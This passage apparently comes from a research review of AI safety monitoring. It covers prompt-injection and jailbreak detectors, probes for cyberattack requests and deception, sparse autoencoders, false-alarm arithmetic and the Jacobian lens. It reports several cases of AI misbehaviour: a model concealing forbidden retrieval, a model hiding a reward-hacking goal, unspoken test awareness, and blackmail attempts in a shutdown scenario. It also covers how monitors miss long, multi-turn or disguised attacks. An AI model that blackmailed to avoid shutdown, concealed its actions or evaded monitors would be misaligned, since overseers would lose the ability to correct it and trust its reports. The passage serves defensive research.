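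In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues used trained lenses to look for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker inserts into the text a model processes. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues repeated the test on larger models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions and recorded the path that the probabilities of the answer options followed from layer to layer. They fitted an outlier detector to paths from clean questions only. It flags a path that has far fewer others close to it than its nearest neighbours do. The attack inserted a command to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

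| AUROC | GPT-2 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classification tasks, logit lens | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Five classification tasks, trained lens | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| All ten tasks, logit lens | 0.844 | 0.920 | 0.862 |
| All ten tasks, trained lens | 0.834 | 0.893 | 0.889 |

Detection was almost perfect on the five classification tasks, which involve simple judgements such as whether a film review is positive. The trained lens was no better there than the logit lens, which needs no training. Both were weaker on questions that require knowledge. At 70B the trained lens did better on these, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on elementary science questions, but 0.80 is still far from reliable.

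The test is also easy, because every attack used the same command, and it changed the model's answer in most cases (a median of 93 percent per task for the 8B model). The recorded path includes the final output, so part of the signal may come from the changed answer. Running the same outlier detector on the final probabilities alone would show how much the earlier layers add. Inserting a harmless sentence of the same length into the clean questions would show whether the detector responds to the command or to any inserted sentence.

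### Detectors without a path

The strongest published scores for detecting harmful text from normal examples alone come from a method that doesn't use a path. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) converts prompts into vectors with three embedding models and describes how each prompt sits among its neighbours in a large collection of safe prompts. One version of the detector scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on six collections of toxic text.

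This may not contradict Saghir's result on hateful tweets, because the two studies made different comparisons. Saghir compared hateful tweets with ordinary ones. Ganguly and colleagues compared toxic text, much of it from social media and comment sections, with safe prompts from collections of instructions for AI assistants. Their detector could score well by distinguishing instructions from tweets, and it might also flag a harmless tweet. On jailbreaks and direct harmful requests, which look more like instructions, its results ranged from 0.96 on one benchmark to 0.58 on XSTest, a set of short, plainly worded questions.

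*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) improves on another common simplification, averaging over tokens. Suppose a familiar text has two tokens at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and an unfamiliar one has them at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both average to $(0,0)$, so no score based on the average can distinguish them. The new method learns which tokens to emphasise. On a model trained to summarise BBC news, with a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar articles, it wrongly accepted 4.7 percent of unfamiliar texts, compared with 27.8 percent for the best earlier method. In translation, the share fell only from 77.1 to 70.4 percent. Hofmann and colleagues doubt that success on particular data sets shows a general ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, since most possible inputs remain untested.

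### Is unfamiliarity the right thing to measure?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better score will not fix most detectors built on image classifiers. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes, so an unfamiliar object can produce features that look like those of a familiar one. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

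One experiment measured how much any score could achieve by training a linear classifier directly on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the largest model tested, the classifier's error was over 5 percent on a difficult collection. Keeping only the most informative feature directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. The best directions differed between kinds of unfamiliar image, so choosing them requires examples of what the detector is supposed to find.

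Even a perfect description of normal inputs doesn't remove this problem. Li and colleagues draw normal values from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from an equally wide curve centred on 2. Ranking by distance from 0, the best option when only the normal curve is known, gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking by the value itself gives 0.921, but choosing that ranking requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar values lie.

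Safety monitoring also requires detecting harm, which even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not do. A poem in a rare dialect may produce an unusual internal state even though the reply is harmless, and a dangerous request written like a homework question may produce an ordinary state and a harmful reply. In Saghir's data, for example, hateful tweets lay closer to the reference than normal tweets did.

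Ganguly and colleagues argue the opposite, that attacks must depart from typical language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is convincing for attacks that rely on strange strings or elaborate disguises, but the group's own weak results on plainly worded questions suggest that it doesn't hold for all harmful requests.

These scores are better defended as detectors of unfamiliar inputs than of harmful ones. Developers test a model on familiar kinds of input, so they know least about its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. A high score then means that the usual safety evidence may not apply, which can be a good reason to send the input to a human or a slower check. Classifiers trained on labelled examples can handle known harms. If this defence is right, the model should make more mistakes, or comply with more harmful requests, on high-scoring inputs than on low-scoring inputs of the same kind.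 Researchers can test this directly, but an AUROC for telling two data sets apart doesn't do so.

### Controls for a credible test

Any such test has to match normal and hostile inputs by length and report how many remain after matching. It also has to match them by topic and source, for example by comparing jailbreaks built around a story with harmless stories, and requests for dangerous recipes with ordinary chemistry questions, ideally from the same users or website.

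Researchers must decide whether high or low scores indicate a hostile text before they look at the test labels. If they choose whichever direction gives the higher AUROC afterwards, the AUROC can never fall below 0.5, so a worthless score looks slightly useful. With 50 normal and 50 hostile texts, the AUROC of a worthless score would average about 0.55.

Finally, the method should be tested on new data from a source that was not used to design it, with every feature and threshold already fixed. Performance on jailbreaks fell from 0.850 to 0.657 within a single source, so a larger drop on a new one would not be surprising. For hostile inputs, the new data should include attacks by people who know how the detector works, because a real attacker can keep rewording a prompt until its path looks normal.

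## Global measures against feature-level methods

A jailbreak, a rare dialect and a long list of numbers can all produce an unusual path through a model's layers, so a global measure that scores only how unusual the path is can be high for all three. Feature-level methods tie a reading to a named concept, but someone has to choose the concept first. Which approach is better for monitoring depends on what it can identify, how well it has worked and what resources it needs.

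### What a rotation leaves unchanged

Singular values and Lyapunov exponents cannot identify concepts, for a geometric reason. Suppose someone rotates the coordinates of the vector that enters each layer, using a rotation matrix $Q_\ell$, and rewrites the layers to compensate. Each new layer undoes the earlier rotation, applies the old function $F_\ell$ and rotates the result:

$$\tilde F_\ell(\tilde h) = Q_{\ell+1}\,F_\ell\big(Q_\ell^\top \tilde h\big), \qquad \tilde J_\ell = Q_{\ell+1}\,J_\ell\,Q_\ell^\top.$$

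The second formula gives the new Jacobian, by the chain rule. Rotations do not change lengths, so the new Jacobian stretches vectors by the same factors as the old one. Over several layers, each $Q_\ell^\top$ meets a $Q_\ell$ and cancels it:

$$\tilde J_{K-1}\cdots \tilde J_0 = Q_K\,\big(J_{K-1}\cdots J_0\big)\,Q_0^\top.$$

All the singular values and finite-time exponents therefore stay the same. If the output weights compensate too, so does every answer.

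In a transformer, the same rotation has to apply at every layer, because the residual connection adds vectors from different layers. Root-mean-square normalization allows this rotation because it depends only on a vector's length, once an engineer has moved its learned scale factors into the neighbouring weights. But the rotation changes every feature's direction. After a random rotation of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a feature's old and new directions would typically be about 0.016 in size, so a probe trained on the original model would be useless on the rotated one.

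A rotated network is still the same model, so a measure of stability should not change under rotation. But singular values, like the Lyapunov spectrum of a recurrent network, could also be identical for networks that do different things, such as one that tracks sentiment and one that tracks review length. Path lengths, angles between successive states and effective rank have the same limitation.

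This argument applies only to the scalar measures. Rotating the activation space rotates the directions that a Jacobian stretches along with the features, so researchers who also record those directions can compare them with the model's outputs. For example, the line attractor in networks trained to classify sentiment was interpretable because it pointed along the readout weights.

### When an alarm needs no meaning

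A monitor that doesn't identify concepts can still be useful if it is only used to choose which conversations a person should read. It might catch something that a feature-level monitor would miss. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels, but someone still has to decide which features to watch, and they will not have chosen features for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. The dictionary may also lack a suitable feature.

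This reply holds only if the score is high for the right cases. It can be low for them, as in the backward ranking of hateful tweets. A score can also look excellent while detecting something an engineer already knows, as the one-bit normalization rule shows. Global measures might catch unforeseen problems, which is a reason to test them but not evidence that they work.

### Probes for misuse and deception

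Google has used probes in a product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the probes with language models that read each prompt and gave a verdict. These are some of the results:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Selected probe | Attention probe | Averaging linear probe |
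|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 87.9% | 99.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 63.3% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 47.6% |
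| Weighted error | 2.04% | 2.64% | 3.53% | 6.18% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so it misses almost every attack in a very long prompt. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 contain the attack, they get only 1/9,000 of the weight in the average. The selected probe scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. It handled long prompts well even though its training data contained only short ones.

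The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language-model judge. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of it outperforms all the language models, but in their results its weighted error is 2.50 percent, slightly worse than two of the three. Combining the methods worked best. The probe classified the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini, but it did not solve the problem of attackers adapting to the monitor.

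Deception is harder to define than a request for a cyberattack. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 linear probes and finds that the design of the system prompt explains 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance, more than the training data or the layer. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved the AUROC by 0.108, compared with only 0.032 for choosing one probe for every kind. The larger figure is an upper bound because the probes were selected using the test results. Experiments with synthetic data suggest that much of this gain is achievable if the kind of deception is known in advance.

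*AgentDecept* (2026) tests for deception by AI agents that use tools under pressure. Its probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini. It detected 56.8 percent of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that gave false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when the false alarm rate was 1 percent. The probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts, and not Gemini's own activations. The result therefore shows that the transcripts contain signs of falsification, which a second model represents while reading them. It does not show whether Gemini represented its own behaviour as deceptive.

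Probes can also be accurate but unnecessary. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports that, in a small reinforcement-learning experiment on arithmetic, the model often cheated in low-effort, obvious ways. The subtle cheating that would have justified a probe almost never appeared, so training could not reinforce it.

### Sparse autoencoders as monitors

The case for sparse autoencoders is that a classifier should learn more easily from recognisable concepts than from raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares the two across many classification tasks. Autoencoder features did better on some tasks, but adding them to ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. Scores often depended more on the task than on the method. Every method scored at least 0.995 on one set of spam messages, while scores on one set of hateful texts ranged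 from 0.61 to 0.81.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) is more favourable, finding that probes on autoencoder features beat probes on raw activations when little computation is available during use. But training the autoencoder took 136 billion tokens, plus 7.7 billion for fine-tuning. A developer who already has an autoencoder has good reason to try it as a monitor, but these results hardly justify training one for that purpose alone.

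Autoencoders may be more useful for investigating a suspicious case than for finding one. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a model that was told not to read certain database records but retrieved the answer to its task through an overly broad search. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. After the answer appeared, features associated with cheating became active, followed by features for avoiding suspicion as the model disguised what it knew. A single number for the whole computation could not have separated the accident from the concealment in this way.

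*Section 4b*, a summary of part of that card, reports that an automated pipeline also monitored transcripts during training, using autoencoder features for reward hacking, deception and other concepts. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic cites interpretability analyses as evidence that the model represented some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

Feature readings can also be hard to interpret, because a higher reading doesn't always mean a higher risk. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe code in Mythos Preview, the model searched for forbidden credentials less often because it refused more. Weakening the feature also reduced the searches, but this time because the model carried on with the task by ordinary means.

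Anthropic also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so, using a probe and an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. The probe was "somewhat noisy" and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer. In simulated audits, the verbalizer and the model's own text together indicated awareness of being tested in 7.6 percent of turns. In ordinary internal use, the verbalizer indicated it in only seven of about 2,700 turns. The contrast is encouraging, but nobody can calculate how often either method was right without knowing whether the model believed it was being tested in each turn.

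### Why most alarms can be false

How many alarms are false depends on how rare the problem is, which AUROC ignores. Let $p$ be the share of bad cases, $d$ the share of them that the monitor detects, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor detects 90 percent of bad conversations and raises false alarms on 5 percent of good ones. Among 100,000 conversations, only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 percent, are real. The false-alarm rate has to fall a long way before most alarms are worth reading:

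| Bad cases | Detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 5% | 0.18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 8.3% |

The lower rate is realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. The true rate could be higher, since this figure includes only the cases that monitoring caught.

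The same arithmetic applies to published monitors. On short prompts, the selected Gemini probe detects 91 percent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 12 percent of the probe's alarms would be real. That is good enough for sending prompts to a slower check but not for banning users.

The *AgentDecept* probe is harder to use. Lowering its false-alarm rate from 2 percent to 1 percent halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the detections, so a smaller share of the alarms is real. These rates are per turn, so if turns were independent, a harmless 20-turn transcript would have a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the 2 percent setting.

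A second monitor helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an independent monitor with the same 90 percent detection rate and 5 percent false-alarm rate checked the 5,085 alarms in the first example, it would keep 81 real and about 250 false ones, raising the share of real alarms to 24 percent. A global measure could be valuable as the second monitor even if it were weaker than a probe. But if length or unusual vocabulary triggers both monitors, the second one removes few of the false alarms.

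### Labels, computation and access

| Method | Labels | Preparation | Computation in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Examples of each behaviour | Fitting a small classifier | One weighted sum per token |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for the dictionary; some to choose and test features | Up to billions of tokens | An extra network layer |
| Largest finite-time exponent | None to calculate it; some to test it as an alarm | None | Repeated forward and backward passes |
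| Language-model judge | None, but a prompt and a test set | Writing the prompt | A second model reads the text |

A linear probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B needs 4,096 multiplications per token, about one two-millionth of what the model itself uses. Estimating an exponent with ten rounds of power iteration takes at least 20 passes through the layers being measured. That could be acceptable for auditing selected conversations, but monitoring every conversation this way would multiply the computation required. Path-based scores, such as the distance between activations at successive layers, avoid these extra passes because they use only vectors the model has already computed.

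Labels are the main expense for probes. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled some of the data for the Gemini probes. Using very long prompts also made training 22 times as expensive. Global measures do not need labels for training, but developers still need labelled cases to choose a threshold for raising an alarm and to test whether the alarm works.

Access to a model's internals is the main constraint on both kinds of method. Probes, autoencoders and path-based scores all require activations, and Lyapunov exponents also require derivatives. Developers and anyone running an open-weight model have both, but a customer who receives only text has neither. *AgentDecept* avoids this restriction by replaying the text through an open model, but this measures the open model rather than the one that wrote the text.

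### The missing comparison

Running both approaches on the same task would be the sensible way to choose between them. Farid, Jaca and colleagues, and Fernando and Guitchounts all measured Jacobians in trained language models, but none compared exponents with a probe or a sparse autoencoder at detecting a failure. Damirchi and colleagues, and separately Badu, came closest by comparing probes with path-based detectors of false answers. But those detectors learned from labels, so neither comparison tests an exponent used without training.

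A fair comparison would test both methods on the same transcripts, with the same labels for choosing thresholds, and count detections at a fixed false-alarm rate. It should also test a monitor that combines the two, since an exponent that does worse than a probe could still detect cases the probe misses.

### The Jacobian lens

Some methods combine the two approaches. The best developed is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced at Anthropic. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the last layer's vectors at that token and all later ones, $t'$. Averaging over tokens and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

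$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying a hidden state by the average Jacobian $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step produces a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model output, now or later, on average across many contexts. In the general formula for a lens, $L$ is $J_\ell$ and $b$ is zero.

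The words come from the output weights and not from the singular values. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, write the direction for word $q$ as

$$j_q = J_\ell^\top w_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i^\top w_q)\,v_i,$$

where $w_q$ holds the output weights for that word. The Jacobian stretches input direction $v_i$ by a factor of $\sigma_i$ and turns it into output direction $u_i$. The term $u_i^\top w_q$ measures how strongly that output promotes the word. If someone rotates the whole residual stream, $j_q$ and the hidden state rotate together and their product stays the same. The lens therefore gives the same words after a rotation, so it overcomes the limitation of using singular values alone.

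Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an assistant, learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens's readings included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for words related to testing cut the share of responses that mentioned a test from 71 to 3 percent, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13. This intervention is better evidence than the word list because it shows that the directions affect behaviour.

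Gurnee and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models while hiding this goal. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 readings even on unrelated prompts, such as simple arithmetic. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens did not find them in the trained model. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. In a real audit, someone would have to notice such words among hundreds of readings, and the experiment does not establish how often suspicious words appear in harmless models.

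The lens takes little computation to run. Checking one word takes no more than a linear probe, and a full ranking takes a matrix multiplication per layer plus the output step. However, the lens gives only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that readings from late layers collapse toward the model's output and become uninformative. Reconstructing a state from a few lens directions never captured more than 10 percent of the variation in activations. Gurnee and colleagues also found that automatic computations can bypass these directions, and they warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might do the same.

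### How the lens relates to Lyapunov exponents

A finite-time exponent measures stretching in one context, while the lens averages over many. Ostrow and colleagues show that this changes which directions rank highest. The largest singular value of the averaged matrix is

$$\sigma_1 = \max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\; a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The first factor, $a(v)$, is the average stretch along direction $v$. Its logarithm divided by the number of layers is a kind of finite-time Lyapunov exponent. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is large if the effect stays the same over later tokens, and $\rho_c$ is large if the effect stays the same across contexts.

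Suppose a direction stretches fourfold in every context ($a = 4$), but its effect has the opposite sign in one context out of four. The average effect is $(4+4+4-4)/4 = 2$, so $\rho_c = 2/4 = 0.5$. A direction that always stretches 2.5-fold with the same sign would rank higher in the lens, although its exponent is smaller. The lens thus favours effects that are consistent as well as strong, which may be why its readings make sense outside a single prompt.

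Ostrow and colleagues found that the lens's directions scored higher than random directions on all three factors in four open models. They also trained small transformers on an artificial task with three hidden variables and varied how long each variable persisted. The lens ranked the variables in the order the theory predicted. These experiments support the explanation of what the lens selects but do not test whether the lens detects misbehaviour.

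The theory also implies that the singular values of an average Jacobian can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians, and Ostrow and colleagues confirmed this in the same four models. The averaged Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts analysed may therefore misrepresent the individual ones.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the effect is concentrated at a few positions, and that averaging over only the strongest 10 to 20 percent of positions, instead of every token, significantly improves the lens. It links the readings to nearby tokens, whereas Ostrow and colleagues emphasise effects that persist over many tokens. Measuring both properties for the same directions would show which matters more.

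### Drift along a known direction

A simpler combination is to choose a direction whose meaning is known and track the model's position along it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for the character a chatbot adopts. They recorded the average activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters while each played up to 275 roles, and again while it answered normally. The Assistant Axis is the normal average minus the average over roles. A lower position along it means the model is less like its usual assistant character.

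In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near their usual position when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In a separate test, a model's position after one turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered harmful questions on the next. Position therefore explains about 15 to 27 percent of the variation, which makes it only a moderate warning sign. It also doesn't distinguish good characters from bad ones. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

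Much of the drift seems to follow the user's messages rather than continue by itself. A text embedding of the latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's next position, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the previous position. Comparing predictions of the next position from the message with and without the previous position would test this directly. A monitor that reads only the user's messages could also serve as a baseline that needs less compute, and it might give much of the same warning.

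Knowing the direction makes it possible to intervene. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, Lu and colleagues replace the state $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min\big(h^\top v - \tau,\ 0\big).$$

This intervention raises the position $h^\top v$ to a chosen minimum $\tau$ if it is below that minimum, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With $\tau = 2$ and a position of 0.5, it adds 1.5 along the axis. Applied to several layers, the method cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using these same evaluations, so the benefit may be smaller on new attacks. An exponent could not guide such an intervention, because it does not specify a direction in which to push the state.

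The lens can help check what such an axis means. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to express persona directions as combinations of a few word directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcripts in which the assistant had drifted out of character. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of the assistant's turns in these transcripts, but not in ordinary conversations. Another model had written the transcripts, so the drift had already happened when Claude read them, and the result shows recognition of an unusual character rather than early warning of one.

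### The model or its trajectories

Sceptics object that dynamical analysis studies the wrong thing. In physics, a short rule often produces complicated motion, so trajectories can reveal a lot that is not obvious from the rule. In a language model, the rule has billions of parameters, and the text it generates may be no more complicated than the rule. On this view, researchers should try to understand the computation inside the model rather than treat it as a black box and classify its trajectories. An exponent could still be useful, but it would not explain how the model reached an answer.

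The strength of this objection depends on where the computation happens. If a model answers after one forward pass, nearly all of it happens inside the layers. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering, and several models may exchange messages, so more of the computation depends on how each step affects the next. The trajectory can then be the right thing to study, as it was with repeated paraphrasing. The paraphrases fell into a two-step cycle that did not depend on one model's weights, and finding the features that represent each word would not have been enough to explain it.

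Feature-level methods do not necessarily resolve the sceptics' objections either. Anthropic had difficulty attributing changes in Mythos Preview's misbehaviour over training to particular features, partly because a feature's effect could also change during training. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes explained more.

The work on sentiment networks explained a computation, but it needed both eigenvalues, to show how long the network retained information, and particular directions, to show what that information was. To explain a transformer's computation similarly, researchers would have to identify the directions along which a disturbance grows, say what they represent, and predict how removing them changes the answer.
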